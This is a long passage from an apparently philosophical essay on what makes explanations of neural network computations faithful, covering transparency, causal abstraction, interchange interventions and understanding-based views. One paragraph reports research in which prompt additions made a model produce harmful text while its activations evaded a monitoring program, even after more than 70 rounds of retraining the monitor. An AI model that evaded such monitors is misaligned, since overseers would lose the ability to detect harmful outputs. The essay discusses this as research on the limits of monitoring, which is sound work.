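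None of this matters much to someone investigating a network, because they don't need to know where a computation is in relation to their own body. They do need to know which network, run and layer an explanation is about. Otherwise, a lit lamp could mean that *h* was on in Network 1 or that *p* was on in Network 2. A caption can supply this information. Currie similarly points out that a viewer who knows when and where someone took a photograph can work out where the scene is.

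Cohen and Meskin agree with Currie and Carroll that location is what matters, but they drop the requirement that the viewer know or believe anything about it. They use the notion of *carrying information*, an objective link between probabilities. A working thermometer carries information about its room because a temperature of 72°F is much more likely when the thermometer reads 72°F than when it doesn't. It carries no information about a second room that happens to be at 72°F.

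Cohen and Meskin hold that we see an object through a process only if the process carries information about where the object is in relation to us. A mirror does this because its image changes when we or the object move, whereas a photograph's image stays the same wherever we take it. They call photographs "spatially agnostic informants" because photographs carry information about how things look but not about where they are. They think this is part of why photographs are so useful, since we can learn from them about things we are in no position to look at. Yetter-Chappell thinks the stolen eyes count against this account as well.

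Cohen and Meskin agree that photographs tell us how things look, which is nearly everything one could want for access. They also explain why people trust photographs more than equally accurate paintings. Viewers can usually recognise a photograph and believe that photographs in general carry visual information, but they usually can't tell whether a particular portrait is accurate. People may trust a reliable type of drawing just as much if they can recognise it, as with the illustrations in a bird guide.

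Explanations in words are at a disadvantage here, because readers normally have to trust someone about where the text came from. Magnus argues that this kind of trust doesn't make a photograph testimony. I may have to trust you that a picture is an unedited photograph, but I don't then have to trust your opinion about what it shows. Similarly, a loan applicant could accept an engineer's word that an explanation came from layer 20 without relying on the engineer's view of what the network did there.

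Instruments that nobody would call transparent can also give excellent access. Hopkins discusses infrared images, in which we see colours and infer temperatures from them. We learn from these images about things we can't see at all, so they are a better model than snapshots for explanations of a network. They can also meet the similarity condition, as long as the shades that people easily confuse stand for similar temperatures. A colour scale on which two nearly identical reds stood for freezing and boiling would not meet it.

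### A painter with no imagination

The most serious objection to natural dependence applies to access as much as to seeing. Yetter-Chappell imagines a painter with a perfect visual memory whose pictures nobody could tell from photographs. He can't imagine anything being different from how he remembers it, so he can't deliberately paint anything he believes to be false. His paintings depend on the scene through his beliefs, but they are as accurate as photographs, and paintings of different scenes would differ from one another in the same ways as photographs of those scenes. It is hard to see why a viewer should learn less from one of his paintings than from a photograph. Pepp likewise concludes that handmade pictures can put us in contact with things.

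Hopkins gives the natural reply that people make mistakes. If any stage between the scene and the picture depends on how someone takes things to be, nothing guarantees that the picture is right. But cameras also go wrong, and if Harold's beliefs play the same role as a digital camera's internal states, as Yetter-Chappell says, then the problem with most painters isn't that they have beliefs.

On Hopkins's account, each stage of the process must preserve information, so that a later stage contains a piece of information only if the earlier stage did. Harold meets this requirement, but ordinary painters don't, because they fill gaps with what they expect to be there. They also leave out what they didn't notice, so the viewer loses the unnoticed details that Holmes valued in photographs. For questions about access, then, it seems best to treat beliefs as a warning sign, because they are a common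 source of content that doesn't come from the thing shown.

### Generated images

Image generators, which make pictures from written prompts, challenge the analogy with photographs in another way. When Magnus asked one for a portrait of Lincoln in a funny hat, it produced a recognisable Lincoln with something like a pom-pom on the back of his head.

The picture depended on Lincoln's appearance, because the program had trained on photographs of him. If he had lost his nose as a boy, the nose in the picture would probably have been different. Neither Magnus's beliefs about Lincoln nor the programmers' affected the picture. Magnus considers the reply that users often choose among several results and refine them, which would make the image depend on their beliefs, but this picture was the first result from the first prompt. Generated images therefore seem to belong with photographs by the standard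 of natural dependence.

Magnus uses the similarity condition to argue that AI-generated images are less transparent than photographs, because they are open to verbal mistakes as well as visual ones. The prompt "Ehbruham Lynkon" produced someone who didn't look much like Lincoln. In the blog post *AI can't let me see Karl Marx*, a prompt for "Karl Marks" produced a street scene, a jar of ointment, a bird on a door knob and a scruffy man in glasses. A request for an orange colour scheme can produce pictures of fruit. Magnus leaves open whether photographs are fully transparent.

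This stretches Walton's condition a little. He was writing about mistakes people make when they rely on a medium, but viewers wouldn't confuse a jar of ointment with Marx, and the program makes its error before they are involved. The extension is reasonable, though, because errors in making a picture can mislead a viewer as badly as errors in reading it.

It also means that an explanation can be a picture without having the advantages of one. Suppose a tool sums up a network's activations in a single word and then draws whatever the word names. If the activations had to do with baseball and the word was "bat", the tool might draw the animal.

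A photograph of Lincoln depends on how he looked at one moment, while the generated portrait depends on how he looked across many photographs, and no moment in his life corresponds to the pom-pom. Similarly, a program trained on thousands of a network's runs could describe what the network usually does. That description would depend on the network, but a reader might learn nothing from it about the run in question.

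### Two tests for explanations of a model

Walton's theory is about pictures, and he made no claim about explanations of neural networks. But we can turn his conditions into two tests for such explanations:

- *Natural dependence*: does the content pass through something that represents what it reports?
- *Similarity*: do near-misses in reading correspond to computations that are really alike?

The wording "something that represents" is broader than "someone's beliefs", because a program that writes explanations may not believe anything. It may still have learned what networks usually do, and this can affect its explanations as a painter's expectations affect a painting.

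Suppose the lender has three ways to produce the sentence "The network weighed the applicant's income." A simple circuit prints it whenever a certain activation passes a threshold. An engineer writes it after studying the activations. A language model trained on thousands of descriptions of lending systems writes it after receiving the activations as input. Then, without anyone knowing, the network switches from weighing income to weighing the number of vowels in the applicant's name. The activation falls below the threshold, and the circuit stops printing the sentence. The engineer and the language model may well go on writing "income", because lenders usually care about income and vowels would be a very unlikely guess. So one good way to apply the test is to change the network in a way no sensible observer would expect.

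An explanation that fails this test can still be correct, and the engineer may be as reliable as Harold. But the reader then learns only what the engineer noticed, and needs some evidence that the engineer is reliable.

Even the circuit differs somewhat from a camera, because somebody had to decide that this activation stands for income. The timing of the sentence depends naturally on the network, but its content depends on the designer's belief about the activation. If the designer was wrong, the sentence will be wrong in the same way every time the circuit prints it. People can recognise a house in a photograph without a label, but an explanation in words always needs something like a label, so natural dependence is harder to achieve in words than it first appears.

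### Near-misses in the toy networks

The similarity test gives another reason to reject the checksum. Misreading one character of "7f3a91c2" produces a code unrelated to any similar run. A complete printout is better but not perfect, since a reader could mistake 0.37 for 0.38 or for 0.87. On a bar chart of the same numbers, a reader would be much more likely to mistake 0.37 for 0.38 than for 0.87.

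Readers can badly misread verbal reports about Network 1. "*h* is now on" and "*h* is not on" describe opposite states but differ by one letter, so confusing them is like confusing "house" with "hearse". Careful readers rarely make this mistake, and better wording can prevent it. Confusions of meaning are harder to prevent. A reader can easily take "the network weighed something that goes with income" to mean "the network weighed income", but only the first is true of a network that uses postcodes.

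Suppose a display shows Network 1 as five lamps, one each for *a*, *b*, *c*, *h* and *y*. The inputs determine *h* and *y*, so if two runs differ by only one lamp, that lamp must be an input, and *h* and *y* are the same in both. For example, a reader who misses the lamp for *c* could confuse the input 111 with 110, but *h* and *y* are on in both cases. A reader who misreads *h* gets a pattern that Network 1 never produces, such as *a* and *b* on with *h* off, and could notice the mistake. The display therefore passes the test for small misreadings.

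A formula is harder to judge. Network 1 computes (*a* AND *b*) OR *c*. A reader who mixes up AND and OR gets (*a* OR *b*) AND *c*. A network that computed this could have the same wiring as Network 1, with the two thresholds swapped, and would give the same output for six of the eight inputs, so the two networks seem similar. But suppose a lender uses the network to approve loans, and *a* stands for a sufficient income, *b* for a steady job and *c* for a guarantor. Network 1 approves an applicant who has only a guarantor, and the other network rejects them, so that applicant wouldn't consider the two similar. Network 2's formula, (*a* OR *c*) AND (*b* OR *c*), looks much less like Network 1's, but it always gives the same output.

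Whether two runs are alike can also depend on the network. Suppose an explanation consists only of the sentence "The conditions for switching on were met", so a reader can't tell whether the input was 001 or 110. In Network 2, both inputs give the same *p* and *q*, so confusing them is fairly harmless. In Network 1, they give different values of *h*, so the same confusion hides that the network reached its answer in two different ways.

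Walton could leave real likeness undefined because everyone can see that a house is more like a barn than like a hearse. People have no such shared sense of which computations are alike. A list of outputs leads readers to confuse Network 1 with Network 2. The list meets the similarity condition if likeness means computing the same function, but not if it means running the same algorithm. The condition is therefore useful only once someone has said which differences count. If a reader wants to know which algorithm ran, those would have to include differences in the intermediate steps and in what happens when someone changes one of them.

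## The view that an explanation must match the steps of the computation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithms trained networks run. Many of them hold that an explanation reveals a computation only if the steps it describes match steps the network takes.

### Explanatory faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a network. It is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily faithful*, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's activations there. The formula (*a* AND *b*) OR *c* is behaviourally faithful to both toy networks, but if we read it as a series of steps, it is explanatorily faithful only to Network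 1.

This view assumes that a network contains something definite for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the *ur-explanation*, an idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, and they argue that each network has only one. Their claim is hard to reconcile with *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which found two algorithms in a single small network.

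The definition also works poorly for the most and least detailed explanations. A printout of every activation matches the network perfectly, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi can exclude it only because they separately require explanations to compress what they explain. An explanation in ordinary words has no numbers to compare with the activations until someone specifies which activations its words refer to.

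### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* makes this correspondence precise by treating both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value, usually from the values of other variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) offer the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability because it defines when a readable algorithm faithfully simplifies an opaque network.

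Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the theory to say what it takes for a system to run an algorithm. Let *L* be the network and *H* the algorithm. One translation, τ, turns states of *L* into states of *H*. Another, ω, turns interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. The two models correspond if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

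τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*)).

So a researcher who changes the network, runs it and translates the output will get the same result as one who makes the corresponding change to the algorithm and runs that.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't settle where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A *constructive abstraction* does, because it gives each variable its own group of units. The groups don't overlap, and some units may not belong to any group.

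Geiger and Icard's example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of items and says whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second, and compares the results. In a small network for this task, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ represent the first two items, one unit computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and another computes *x*₂ − *x*₁, and each replaces a negative result with 0. If the first two items match, both units are 0. If they differ, exactly one unit is positive. The algorithm's variable for whether the first pair matches therefore corresponds to whether the two units are equal, although neither unit carries this information alone.

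### Copying a state from one run into another

The standard test for such a correspondence is an *interchange intervention*, which copies an internal state from one run into another:

1. Run the network on a *source* input and record the state of the chosen units.
2. Run it on a *base* input, but replace the state of those units with the recorded one.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

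The copied value is always one that the network produces for some real input, whereas a made-up value might never occur.

Suppose we suspect that both toy networks compute *a* AND *b* as an intermediate step. We take the run on 001 as the source and the run on 110 as the base. Both networks normally output 1 on either input.

| Copied from the run on 001 into the run on 110 | Output |
|---|---|
| Network 1: *h* | **0** |
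| Network 2: *p* | **1** |
| Network 2: *q* | **1** |
| Network 2: *p* and *q* | **1** |

In Network 1, *h* is 0 in the source run and *c* is 0 in the base run, so copying *h* into the base run makes the output 0. In Network 2, *p* and *q* are 1 in both runs, so copying them changes nothing. A single pair of runs can therefore distinguish two networks that give the same output for every input.

Confirming that a network runs an algorithm takes more work, because the prediction must hold for every pair. Researchers usually test a sample and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

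This score can be high even when the hypothesis is wrong. The toy networks have eight possible inputs, which give 64 ordered pairs of runs, and swapping *h* changes Network 1's output in only 12 of them. If a researcher mistook a disconnected unit in Network 2 for *h*, copying that unit would never change the output. That is the correct result for the other 52 pairs, so the mistaken hypothesis would score 81%.

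### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

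To get interpretable parts, Lindsey and colleagues built a *replacement model*, which approximates the original's activations with 30 million *features*. Each feature is active on only a few inputs, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then drew an *attribution graph*, which shows the features active on this prompt and how strongly each influences the others. After they removed minor features and grouped similar ones by hand, the graph contained a two-step route in which "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" led to "Austin". It also contained a shortcut that skipped the intermediate step.

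They tested the two-step route by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features for saying a capital. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. They also took the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland and activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the "Texas" features. The model answered "Sacramento".

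A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not by itself explain that answer, so the result is good evidence that something like "Texas" was an intermediate step. However, the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, and some replacements that weren't US states needed stronger activation, so the test was looser than a strict interchange intervention.

The main caveat is that the features belong to the replacement model, which doesn't reproduce the original's activations exactly. The graph fills the gaps with error terms that nobody can interpret. The replacement model also copies the original's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words, without explaining them. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about Claude, and the interventions support its main route but don't show that the graph is complete. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave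 them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Any algorithm in any network

In trained networks, a variable such as "the first pair match" is often spread over many units that also carry other information. Researchers therefore allow an *alignment map*, which re-describes a layer's activations in new coordinates without losing any information. They swap the value of one new coordinate between runs and then convert back. *Distributed alignment search* adjusts the map automatically so that as many swaps as possible have the effects they would have in the algorithm. Researchers looking for the pair-matching algorithm in a trained network couldn't find it in separate groups of neurons, but they found it after rotating the coordinates.

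Maps can be much more complicated than rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what follows if researchers allow any reversible map at all. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different states at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
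- At every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of every network that solves it, as long as interventions use only values that arise from real inputs. Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are mostly realistic for language models, although the second and third can fail.

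The toy networks help show how this happens. Network 2 violates the second assumption because *p* and *q* are the same for 001 and 110, which is why the interchange test worked. We can add four spare units to the layer that contains *p* and *q*. Three copy *a*, *b* and *c*, the fourth is always off, and none affects anything. The network still reaches its answers through *p* and *q*, but its state now identifies the input.

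With these spare units, someone can construct a map that appears to find *h*. The map reads the value of *h* from the copies of *a* and *b*. When a researcher swaps in a different value, the map switches on the fourth spare unit to mark the state as altered, and sets *p* and *q* to values that produce Network 1's output. For example, if the researcher copies the value of *h* from 001 into 110, the map switches *p* and *q* off, and the output becomes 0. All 64 pairs agree with Network 1's algorithm, so Network 2 passes the test even though it doesn't run that algorithm.

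Sutter and colleagues found that programs can learn such maps in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names occur and then picks the right name. They tested Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, and only the larger ones learned the task. With a complicated enough map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights.

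A random model doesn't run a sensible algorithm for choosing names, so the map must supply most of the computation, much as the weights did for the reader who decoded a list of first-layer activations.

Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. In a version of the pair-matching task, accuracy for one proposed algorithm stayed at about 50% even with complicated maps, probably because the maps were still not powerful enough. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new ones.

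### What justifies a restriction

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. Most researchers allow only *linear* maps (rotations, for example), in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. On the name task, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model. This seems like the right behaviour for a test, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't support that intuition with an argument.

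One argument for linear maps is that a neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can easily use information that is encoded linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention a similar rule of thumb in neuroscience. They also report that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a large pretrained language model. But most studies look only for linear encodings, so this is weak evidence that non-linear ones don't exist. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences do use a non-linear code, in which the size of a value indicates a symbol's position. If a language model used a similar code, a researcher who allowed only linear maps might wrongly conclude that a step was missing.

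Even a linear map can make a model appear to use steps that it doesn't. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female and affects nothing. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction in the activations that controls the verb. Swapping the combined coordinate then makes "the woman" take the verb "are", as if the model used gender to choose between singular and plural. They call such a combination a *parasite feature*. They prove that such linear maps exist whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. They also prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

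A more worrying example involves a step that researchers had seriously proposed. People carry a one when adding 27 and 64, because 7 + 4 is more than 9, but not when adding 18 and 11. Copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and Yao's group found a map that produced such changes in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. The map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment to just two coordinates.

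Removing those two coordinates from the model's activations lowered its accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random coordinates left it at about 99.1%. The coordinates could control the answer, but the model added almost as well without them. This result doesn't show that the model adds without carrying, because it may still represent the carried one somewhere else, perhaps non-linearly.

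Other researchers want to use knowledge of the task to restrict which maps are considered. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes using linguistic theory for this. That would rule out steps like the one from gender to verb number. Linguistic theory would help less if a model handled language in a way no linguist had thought of.

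Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem differently. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can find in it, but deny that every such algorithm explains much. They describe a circuit for the pair-matching task that computes the whole answer in one step. A separate unit records whether the first pair matches but has no effect on the output. With a complicated enough map, this circuit implements the algorithm that checks each pair in turn. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that many people would deny that it does, and suggest that those people are really thinking about whether the algorithm is a good explanation of the circuit.

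People who hold this view think a good explanation should predict what a system will do with new inputs. If a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by checking each pair in turn, we would expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too. They cite work in which finding an algorithm's variables in a language model helped to predict the model's behaviour on altered tasks, such as a question that gave prices in Turkish lira. That work used linear maps to find the variables.

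Generalisation seems the best of these justifications, because it doesn't require us to assume how a network stores information. A map that fails on new names probably fits the old names rather than the model. But the parasite features worked on held-out test examples, so success on more inputs of the same kind isn't enough. A researcher should also check that the network relies on the step. Geiger and colleagues' broad sense of "implement" doesn't much help someone who wants to know which algorithm ran, since the network would usually count as implementing every candidate.

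### Many states for one step

A different objection comes from *multiple realizability*, the philosophical idea that physically different states can play the same role. Pain, for example, might involve different physical states in humans and octopuses. Similarly, a network might carry out the same step with different activations on different occasions, or with several groups of units at once.

Suppose Network 3 has two copies of *h*, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and its output is on whenever *h*₁, *h*₂ or *c* is on. If we copy only *h*₁ from the run on 001 into the run on 110, the output stays at 1 because *h*₂ is still on. A researcher could easily conclude that the network doesn't compute *a* AND *b*, although both units compute it. Copying both units changes the output to 0, but nobody can try every combination of units in a large network.

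Real language models have similar backups. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when they disabled a layer of a language model, later layers typically made up for about 70% of the lost effect. This is also why Sutter and Yao's group say that removing the two coordinates gives strong evidence, not proof, that Llama doesn't use them.

Bailey and colleagues (2024) showed that someone can exploit this flexibility. They found additions to a prompt that made a model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless to a monitoring program. They retrained the monitor to recognise the latest attack more than 70 times, and each time they could find another that evaded it. An explanation that correctly described how the model usually represents harmful requests could therefore miss the cases a monitor is meant to catch.

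Multiple realizability is a stronger objection to layer-by-layer matching than to causal abstraction. Causal abstraction lets many network states correspond to one value of a variable, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ can form a single group that stands for *h*. Someone still has to find the right groups, though, and there may be several ways to group the states. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the map between a network and its abstraction is not unique.

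### The shortest faithful description

In causal abstraction, a researcher usually starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) instead divide the network into simpler parts and look for an algorithm in the result. They also avoid tying explanations to layers, because a network can spread one step over several layers or perform several steps in a single layer.

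*Compositional faithfulness* requires an explanation to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what each part does, within some margin of error. The parts must also fit together to produce the behaviour of the whole. On this view, the best explanation is the shortest one that meets this standard. Its length includes any corrections needed to reproduce the network's behaviour, and there is a limit on how much correction is allowed.

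This view rightly rules out the contrived map for Network 2. No one could reconstruct the units *p* and *q* from an explanation based on Network 1's algorithm, so that explanation isn't compositionally faithful. The map also takes longer to describe than the three simple rules the network follows.

However, the result depends on what researchers must preserve when they divide up a network. In the strict version, they replace each original part with smaller parts that together do exactly what it did. Gauderis and colleagues say that in practice, researchers relax this and require only that the overall output stay nearly the same. That would be a mistake for anyone who wants to know which algorithm ran. Network 1 gives the same outputs as Network 2 with two rules instead of three, so it would count as the better description of Network 2.

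The shortest description may also not be the easiest to understand. Gauderis and colleagues consider the effort of relating a network's parts to human concepts separately from the description's length, since that effort depends on what the reader already knows. They expect shorter descriptions to usually be easier to understand, but they base this on a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi that people can understand most of the important behaviour of systems that have learned general rules.

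## The view that the reader's understanding decides

Some philosophers think an explanation succeeds when it gives its reader the understanding they need, even if it omits or distorts most of the mechanism. For example, a rejected loan applicant will probably learn nothing from a complete and accurate circuit diagram of the lender's network. But if the lender writes "Your debts were too high for your income", the applicant may learn why the network rejected them, although the sentence leaves out nearly everything the network did.

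### Explanations as idealizations

Fleisher holds that a system is transparent to a person if and only if that person can understand it well enough, so the same network can be transparent to an engineer and opaque to an applicant. On his account, a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. An applicant, for example, might use it to work out what would have changed the decision.

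Fleisher uses this account to defend LIME. To explain a loan decision, LIME makes many altered versions of the application, for example by changing the salary or the debts, and records how the network classifies each one. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original.

Critics call it rationalization to explain a network with a simple formula. The formula doesn't compute the same function as the network and sometimes gives a different answer, so they doubt that it can provide much understanding. Fleisher accepts both points. The formula has to be imperfect, because a simple formula that always agreed with the network could replace the network. But he denies that these faults prevent understanding, because scientists learn a great deal from models with the same faults.

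His main example is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas to the amount of gas. The law falsely assumes that molecules never interact, but students who learn it still come to understand something about gases. Biologists use an even less realistic model to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. It assumes that the population is infinite and reproduces asexually, neither of which is true of bats, but it lets biologists isolate the long-term benefit of returning favours.

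Such deliberate falsehoods are called *idealizations*. Fleisher thinks they help by making a model simple enough to grasp, showing which factors make no difference, and directing attention to one causal pattern among many. He finds all three benefits in LIME. In one case, a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies well, but LIME's pictures greyed out the animals and left the snow visible. Developers could see that the classifier relied on the background, even though it didn't use a linear formula.

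This seems a good defence of LIME as a way to find out which inputs mattered. It doesn't help someone who wants to know what the network did with those inputs, though Fleisher thinks most applicants have little use for that information. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that imperfect explanations of this kind can give people a weak grasp of a model as a whole, but not an understanding of why it produced its outputs. Fleisher's defence was meant to secure that understanding. On stricter accounts, it requires knowing how the model actually reached its outputs, and LIME offers at most a way it could have done so.

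### Understanding as an ability

Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, proposes that researchers aim for understanding instead of trying to define explanation. Most philosophers of science require explanations to be true, but he thinks this is impossible for many networks. Understanding is compatible with some falsehood. It also depends on the audience, and a parole officer who uses a network will never know it as a computer scientist does. Explaining a network's output cannot settle whether people should trust it, because that depends partly on their goals and how much risk they can accept.

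In a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez treats understanding as an ability. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student knows that carbon dioxide causes global warming but doesn't understand the warming without some grasp of how the greenhouse effect connects the two. Researchers can test for understanding because people who understand something can say what would happen if parts of it changed, and can often fix it or exploit it.

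Páez disagrees with Fleisher about which methods pass such a test. He thinks methods like LIME show people which features mattered but not why. He prefers a simple model of the whole network, such as a decision tree, which lets readers follow the branches their own case didn't take. He cites an experiment in which people who saw only counterfactuals ("with a higher income, you would have been approved") were no better at identifying the decisive factor, or at predicting new outputs, than people who saw no explanation. Rules helped people identify the factor but not predict new outputs, so even the kind of explanation he prefers has only mixed support.

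One of his arguments against true explanations is weak. He says that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, partly because many different sets of weights would predict equally well. That would matter to someone trying to infer the weights from the outputs, but engineers who have the network can read them directly. His better argument is close to Zednik's point that having the weights isn't the same as understanding them.

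### Beliefs, goals and credences

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, raises a different worry about accounts of circuits. A researcher who finds that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in an AI system can't tell from this alone whether the system is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the full sentence wouldn't be enough either. If a system represents "Lenders often reject members of some group", it might believe this or have it as a goal, and the difference matters.

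Chalmers therefore wants researchers to identify *propositional attitudes*, such as beliefs, goals and credences (degrees of belief). His long-term aim is *thought logging*, in which one system would list another's important attitudes as they changed. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. To avoid a dispute about whether machines have minds, he allows attitudes in a sense thin enough that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees.

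An account of circuits could correctly trace every activation that raised the score of the queen move without revealing whether the program was trying to win or lose. Chalmers argues that a description of an algorithm may predict everything a system does without explaining why the system did it. He still accepts several kinds of explanation, and says that algorithmic ones will often predict better.

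The reader's understanding matters less in Chalmers's proposal than in Fleisher's. People want to know about goals because they explain one another's behavior in terms of goals, but a log that listed the wrong goals would be false however well they understood it. It is hard to decide what makes a log true. Chalmers suggests looking at what an internal state correlates with and what it causes, but he says that nobody has a complete theory of this, and that theories based only on effects often allow several answers. So it may be no easier to show that a network has a single set of goals than to show that it runs a single algorithm.

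### When a distortion becomes a deception

In 2021, the Dutch health institute built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, but that nitrogen from farms spread much further. This put too much blame on farms, and the simplification was later dropped. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks why this simplification failed when the ideal gas law, which is also false, succeeds.

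Under her framework, whose name stands for "Separating Idealization from Deceptive 'Explanations'", an evaluator judges a method in stages. They first ask what purpose the explanation has, then what kind of idealization would suit that purpose. They test the method against the values behind that kind of idealization. They also check whether the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits. A method fails if it falls short at any stage or if the stages don't fit together.

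Sullivan applies this to LIME and to SHAP, which uses game theory to divide the credit for a decision among its features. She assumes that they aim at *minimalist* idealization, which keeps the factors that make a difference and distorts only those that don't. The gas law meets this standard. Physicists can add corrections for the interactions between molecules, and at low pressure and high temperature the corrections change almost nothing. For a network *b* and a simpler explanation model *e*, she considers these tests:

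- *Map*: *e*(*x*) = *b*(*x*) for every input *x*.
- *Elimination*: removing any of the features that *e* treats as irrelevant leaves the network's decision unchanged.
- *Probability*: one of the other tests holds with a probability above some threshold.

LIME and SHAP fail the map test. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method matched the network only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly, but other researchers had built classifiers for which LIME and SHAP failed to show the most important feature. A dishonest lender could therefore fool these methods, but we can't infer from this how often they fail on ordinary networks. Her conclusion that they fail widely is thus better supported for the map test than for elimination.

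The elimination test also has trouble with decisions that have more than one sufficient reason. Suppose an applicant to the lender that uses Network 1 has a sufficient income, a steady job and a guarantor, so the input is 111. One explanation names only the guarantor, and another names only the income and the job. Both pass, because the output stays on whether we switch off *a* and *b* or only *c*. If we preferred the explanation with fewer factors, we would choose the guarantor, although *h* was on too. Since these tests compare only inputs and outputs, any explanation that passes for Network 1 also passes for Network 2.

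Counterfactual explanations fail for another reason. They can mislead by omission, even when a lender generates them from the network itself and each one is true. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) imagine a lender that lists the changes in income, job tenure and loan size that would have led to approval, but omits that the applicant would also have been approved if she had been a man. The applicant gets usable advice but a badly misleading account of the decision. Sullivan sees this as a mismatch of purposes, because advice has to concern things people can change, while the main reason for a decision may be something they can't. She thinks advice can legitimately omit that reason, as long as nobody presents the advice as an explanation of the decision.

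A distortion or omission therefore seems to become deceptive when it changes the answer to the reader's question and the reader can't tell. Physicists know when the gas law stops working, but few loan applicants know that LIME considers only small changes. If LIME marks the number of existing loans as unimportant, an applicant may conclude that it could never matter, even though a large enough change would have reversed the decision. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) proposes a standard for scientific uses of AI called "bounded factivity", or truth within openly stated limits. That standard would help here, but someone would first have to find the limits.

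### Feeling that one understands

People often think they understand things better than they do. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes work by Rozenblit and Keil on the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people felt they knew how a bicycle or a zip works until someone asked them to explain it in detail. It also cites a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had read explanations of an AI system felt they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

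An explanation can give readers a feeling of understanding even if it is unconnected to the computation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers to hard science and mathematics problems from the language model DeepSeek R1. Some people also saw the reasoning R1 had written before answering, or a summary of it. Others saw a justification that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. People found R1's reasoning and the summaries the least helpful for understanding how R1 had reached its answer. They found V3's justification more helpful, even though V3 had no part in producing that answer.

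Fleisher and Páez can reply that a reader who feels enlightened but is wrong doesn't understand, so the explanation has failed. Fleisher distinguishes understanding from the "aha!" feeling, and Páez would test people's abilities instead of asking them how they feel. This is a good reply, but it depends heavily on the choice of test.

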